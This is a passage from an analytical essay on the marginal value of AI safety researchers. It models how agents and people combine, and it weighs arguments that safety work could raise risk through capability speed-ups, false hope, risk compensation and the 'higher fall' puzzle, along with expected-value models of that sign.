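If the agents' output then quadruples while the original 1,100 people stay, s falls from a half to a fifth, and doubling the human staff would lower the risk by only 1.3%. Many future doublings of effort might come from cheaper or more capable agents and need no new staff. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that automated researchers could do a huge amount of empirical work, including testing ways to evaluate other AI systems.

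To work out s, an analyst has to convert agent-hours into human effort. Five agents working for 48 hours supply 240 agent-hours, which equal 240 hours of research if an agent-hour counts as much as a researcher's hour. Bloom and colleagues' method instead divides spending by wages. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent, not counting the computing for training, and $150 an hour to their human researchers, so by this method the 240 agent-hours equal 6.4 human hours. Neither conversion works for every task, because an agent may do the work of several engineers on one part of a project and contribute nothing to the part that needs judgement.

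The calculation of s also assumes that people and agents do separate work, so their contributions add. Agents may instead multiply what people can do, which would make the people who direct them more valuable. The next table compares three possibilities. In each, human staff initially supply half of the effort and r is 5%.

| How people and agents combine | Extra effort from doubling the human staff | Fall in risk |
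|---|---|---|
| Their work adds up, and the agents' work stays fixed | 50% | 3.0% |
| Effort is the square root of people × agents, and the agents' work stays fixed | 41% | 2.5% |
| Each person directs a set number of agents, and more agents are available | 100% | 5.0% |

In the third case, a newcomer produces twice as much as before, but so does everybody else. Each newcomer still adds 1/1,100 of the total, so the marginal effect is still 6.7 microdooms. The effect would rise only if people who can direct agents well were scarcer than researchers in general. If only 200 of the 1,100 had that skill, and all the useful work depended on them, one more such person would avert 37 microdooms, while another researcher without the skill might add almost nothing.

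Wen and colleagues support this view, writing that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimise. Their agents also did better when each was given a different direction. But Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents with ideas written by experienced researchers. Five agents, each given a different human idea, explored more widely at first but converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts. In that study, people contributed most by choosing the failures, checking the benchmarks by hand and setting limits on refusals. If that holds elsewhere, the extra people worth hiring are those who can tell whether a result makes a system safer.

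Neither study varied the number of people. An experiment could give one, two or four researchers the same pool of agents and the same safety problem, then have outside experts judge the results without knowing the team size. This would show which row of the table is closest to the truth for that kind of work, though it would still not measure r.

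## Arguments that more researchers could raise the risk

Hassan's calculator does not account for safety research that does harm. Michael Dickens, commenting in April 2026 on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, called this the biggest thing missing from the model. If extra research makes a catastrophe more likely, r is negative. At r = −5%, doubling the field raises a 10% risk to 10.5%, and the formula gives lives lost per researcher instead of lives saved.

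### Research that speeds up AI

Dickens believes that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. He would have preferred more theoretical work with no direct commercial use. A much-discussed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. This helps the model follow instructions reliably, which makes it safer in some ways but also a better product.

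We can estimate how large a speed-up would cancel the benefit. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and 1,100 people work on safety, producing 5,500 researcher-years. A field of 2,200 would produce as much in two and a half years, so the newcomers would have to bring the danger forward by more than two and a half years for the larger field to do less work than the smaller one. That seems unlikely. But if the danger comes even one month sooner, a field of 1,100 people loses 92 researcher-years, about as much as 18 of them produce in five years. A few commercially useful techniques could therefore cancel the work of many careful people. The calculation also leaves out the time that governments would lose.

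A defender of RLHF can reply that companies want obedient products and would soon have developed similar methods without people worried about catastrophe. If so, the safety researchers hardly sped AI up, but they also deserve little credit for making it safer, because the companies would have done that too.

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* gives an example involving money instead of research. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI millions of dollars in its early years, which may have increased the risk by helping to build what later became a leading commercial developer. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have fared without the grant, so the case shows how such harm could happen, but we can't use it to estimate how large the harm was.

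### False hope and crowding out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented on Hassan's post that it is very hard for AI safety work to have no effect and quite easy for it to have a bad one. In his view, even nonsense does harm by distracting people, and researchers who exaggerate their results feed a false belief that the problem is coming under control. A commenter on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* similarly worried that alignment might be unsolvable and that more people working on it could create a false sense of security.

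False hope raises the risk only if somebody acts on it. For example, a regulator might drop a rule, or a company might release a system it would otherwise have held back. A weak paper that nobody relies on mostly wastes its author's time, so r is near zero rather than negative. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore more convincing for well-publicised work than for the average paper.

Dickens also suggested, with less confidence, that research on current models crowds out longer-term work. He doubts that such research will help much with AI far more capable than people. For illustration, suppose only 220 of the 1,100 researchers do work that affects the risk, and doubling their number would cut the risk by 10%. If the field doubles by expanding other work, and better jobs there draw away 40 of the 220, the risk rises by about 3%. If the expansion instead adds 40 recruits to the 220, the risk falls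 by 2.5%.

Some researchers who defend work on current models accept that it can backfire. One of them puts the chance that any particular community within AI safety makes things worse at 10% or more, yet expects the field as a whole to reduce the risk substantially. This researcher argues that most progress in the world comes from practical, incremental engineering, and that if the outcome could go either way, many different improvements should be able to change it for the better. This is a good reply to someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, but a weaker one to someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain with present methods, or that researchers can't tell which changes are improvements.

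A researcher on the other side of that exchange thought only the theoretical study of agents and attempts to understand what happens inside models were robustly good. He was unsure whether RLHF, evaluations and most governance work helped or harmed. Even if the two sides agreed on how much good each area does, they could expect different results from doubling the field if they expected the new researchers to join different areas.

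### When developers feel safer

When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation. The standard example is a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who concluded that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. AI developers could similarly respond to safety improvements by deploying more capable systems.

A small model shows when this matters. Let S be the level of safety, and let C be the capability of the system that a developer deploys, measured by how much the developer gains if nothing goes wrong. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and a world without the system at k, and therefore chooses C to maximise

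(k + C) × e^(−C/S)

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or no deployment at all if S is below k. The risk is then

1 − e^(k/S − 1)

If k is zero, the risk is 63% whatever the value of S, because the developer responds to each improvement in safety by adding just enough capability to cancel it. If k is positive, meaning that the developer prefers a world without the system to a catastrophe, safety work raises the risk. If k is negative, safety work still reduces the risk, but by less than it would if C stayed fixed.

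These results assume that more capability always brings more benefit. In practice, a developer will eventually have little use for more. In the table, k is 10 and capability beyond 40 is assumed to add no benefit.

| Safety, S | Capability the developer chooses | Risk | Risk if capability stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 63% |
| 20 | 10 | 39% | 39% |
| 40 | 30 | 53% | 22% |
| 80 | 40 | 39% | 12% |
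| 160 | 40 | 22% | 6% |
| 320 | 40 | 12% | 3% |

At first, better safety makes the developer willing to deploy systems it would otherwise have considered too dangerous, so the risk rises until S reaches 50. After that, the developer already has all the capability it wants, and further safety work reduces the risk. Aviation probably followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes, but once flying was common, more safety work saved lives. Where the benefits of capability tail off gradually, as they usually do, compensation also fades gradually and cancels only part of the gain from safety work.

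Doubling the number of researchers falls far short of doubling S. When the risk is small, it is roughly C/S, so if r is 5%, doubling the field raises S by about 5%. A developer who responds by raising C by 5% cancels the whole benefit.

In the model, the false hope Yudkowsky describes could also raise the risk. If S is 40 but the developer believes it is 80, the developer deploys a capability of 40 instead of 30, which increases the risk from 53% to 63% without any change in S.

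Compensation can happen only if safety concerns are holding the developer back. A company that already deploys everything it can build cannot deploy more when safety improves. Restraint may become more common as systems offer larger benefits and pose larger dangers, and compensation would then matter more. But much safety research helps developers learn how dangerous their systems are. That should make the most optimistic developer more cautious, and this is the developer most likely to continue when others stop. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can therefore reduce C, and so can a legal limit.

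The developer in this model bears all the losses from a catastrophe, but real companies bear only some of them. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls the result a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion and society $30 billion, while a disaster would cost the company $50 billion and society $1,000 billion. The company releases the system if the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 3%. Safety work that lowers the chance from 30% to 10% therefore leads to a release that leaves society worse off, while work that lowers it to 1% leaves both better off.

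*Safeguarding the Safeguards* also points out that alignment does harm when the person an AI obeys wants to misuse it. Then r could be positive for the risk of losing control of AI and negative for misuse, and its sign for the total risk would depend on which danger is larger.

### A higher fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could do harm even if they don't change anyone's attitude to risk. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They see the same structure in AI and set out four premises:

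- A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the argument seems sound but its conclusion is implausible, and consider three kinds of reply.

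An optimist argues that failure is not certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They add that near-perfect safety requires very precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger stayed roughly in balance, random fluctuations would eventually let the danger get ahead.

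The disagreement depends on how quickly the yearly chance of failure falls. If it stays at 1%, failure is certain in the long run, but if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance over all time is about 2%. Fallible safeguards make such a decline difficult but not impossible. If failure isn't certain, the third premise is no longer enough to decide the question. Safety work that prevents 5% of failures is worthwhile unless it makes the remaining ones more than about 5.3% worse on average.

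Someone who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% can still accept that failure is certain, because failure includes far smaller events, such as one that kills 10,000 people. For them, the argument is about how bad the failure will be.

A second reply is that researchers could limit the damage from failures instead of preventing them. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI has released, but doubt that such measures could contain a very powerful system. They concede that a measure can both prevent failures and make them less harmful. For example, handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, so the higher climb might be safer.

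The third reply is to look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. We can save only the village. Saving it makes the first disaster much worse, because the town is now destroyed first, but saving the village is obviously right. They answer that AI differs because we can't be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway. An early disaster might prompt better precautions, and a good safety record might attract money that brings the final disaster closer. They accept that this makes the overall effect complicated.

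I think this is the weakest part of the argument, because the climber's first fall ends the climb, but developers may repair a failed system and continue. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each new climb. That reasoning shows that each failure would be milder without safety measures, but there would also be more failures, and the total harm could be greater. Forgoing safety measures helps only if an early failure makes people stop, or at least proceed much more carefully.

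### Adding the sign to the calculation

After reading Dickens's comment, Hassan suggested splitting the estimate into two branches. In one, with a 90% chance, each doubling of staff cuts the risk by 10%. In the other, with a 10% chance, each doubling raises it by 10%. The expected reduction is

0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%

Suppose the work has probability p of helping. If it helps, it reduces the risk by g, and if it doesn't, it increases the risk by h. The expected r is then p × g − (1 − p) × h, which is positive only when p is greater than h/(g + h). If g and h are equal, p has to exceed 50%. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, p has to exceed 75%.

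Hassan's branches therefore reduce the value of a doubling by a fifth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in r. A 10% chance of harm matters much more if the harm could be large. For example, with g at 5% and h at 45%, the expected r is zero.

The 8% reduction applies only to the first doubling. With each further doubling, the risk keeps growing in the harmful branch, while in the helpful branch there is less left to remove. After ten doublings, the expected risk is 57% of its original level, compared with 43% if every doubling cut it by 8%. Researchers who find out along the way which branch they are in can avoid most of this loss.

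Hassan asked whether the split was too crude. Dickens wasn't sure, but he thought adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a theory of why past safety work did harm and how to avoid doing the same harm again. He wouldn't advise anyone to start a career in the field without such a theory. A newcomer who can recognise harmful projects has a higher p than the field's average.

Some people refuse to give p a value. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that the consequences of this work are too complex for anyone to know whether its expected value is positive. One reason it gives is that humanity might spread factory farming through space if it survives. That possibility affects whether reducing the risk is good, but it doesn't change r. One reader replied that with so much at stake, it would be an extreme coincidence if doing nothing were best, and asked why doubters don't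 work to increase the risk. The reply shows that an expected effect of exactly zero is unlikely, but it gives no reason to think the effect is positive.

### Rethink Priorities' model

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that includes the chance of a project backfiring. The model compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws 150,000 random combinations of values from those ranges. In each combination, a project to reduce existential risk may succeed, do nothing or make extinction more likely.

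Mo Putera, another commenter on Hassan's post, reported that the default settings for a small AI misalignment project in Rethink Priorities' model were a 96.4% chance of no effect, a 70% chance of a good outcome if there is an effect, and a 30% rise in the probability of extinction if the outcome is bad. Rethink Priorities' introduction to the model mentions only a "nontrivial chance" that AI projects backfire, so these percentages come from Putera's report.

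The last figure, 30%, makes more sense as a share of the benefit of success than as an increase in total risk, so that a backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good. A 30% increase in a total risk of 10% would be 3 percentage points, or 30,000 microdooms. But a reader in the discussion of *Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* quoted the small project's expected reduction as between 1 and 55 microdooms. With those numbers, the project would do far more harm than good on average.

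On that reading, the project has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. Its expected benefit is 2.2% of the benefit of a success, about 13% less than if it could never backfire. The expected benefit would fall to zero if a backfire did 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good. Putera instead concluded that anyone averse to risk should prioritize finding out whether the work helps or does harm.

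The defaults are not evidence about the true odds. One of the model's developers told readers to put "very little trust" in them, because the team had tried and failed to agree on values that reflected the best evidence. The developer also thought an AI project costing billions of dollars might have a higher chance of having some effect than the default, but a lower chance that the effect would be good. If so, a funder shouldn't assume that suddenly doubling the field has the same odds as adding one more small project.

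Rethink Priorities also warns that the model draws each quantity independently. If AI projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, the projects' expected value could be massively negative, even with the same average chance of a backfire.

### Evidence on the sign

Most of the direct evidence is favourable. When researchers hold the AI system fixed and add a safeguard or corrective training, they can often measure an improvement, as the UK AI Security Institute did with jailbreaks and Chen and colleagues did with known failures. But these measurements don't cover how developers, investors and governments respond, and the arguments for a negative r are mostly about those responses.

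The best evidence on such responses comes from driving. Studies of professional stock-car racing have found strong compensation, perhaps because going slightly faster greatly improves a driver's chance of winning. Many studies of ordinary driving and other activities have found little or none, and safety measures usually seem to reduce accidents. Short studies can miss compensation, though, because people may need years to notice that something has become safer and respond. AI companies in close competition may resemble racing drivers more than commuters, but nobody appears to have measured compensation among them.

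The evidence that safety research speeds up AI is also indirect. Scores on some safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so work that raises them may make models more useful without making them safer. This fits Dickens's view, but it doesn't show that the work brought dangerous AI closer.

Companies' release decisions could provide better evidence. If Anthropic would have held back Claude Opus 4 without its stricter safeguards, the safeguards made the release possible, and their net effect depends on how the risk from a protected model in wide use compares with the risk from an unreleased one. If Anthropic would have released the model anyway, the safeguards reduced the risk. Records of what companies planned to do before a safeguard was ready would help distinguish these cases.
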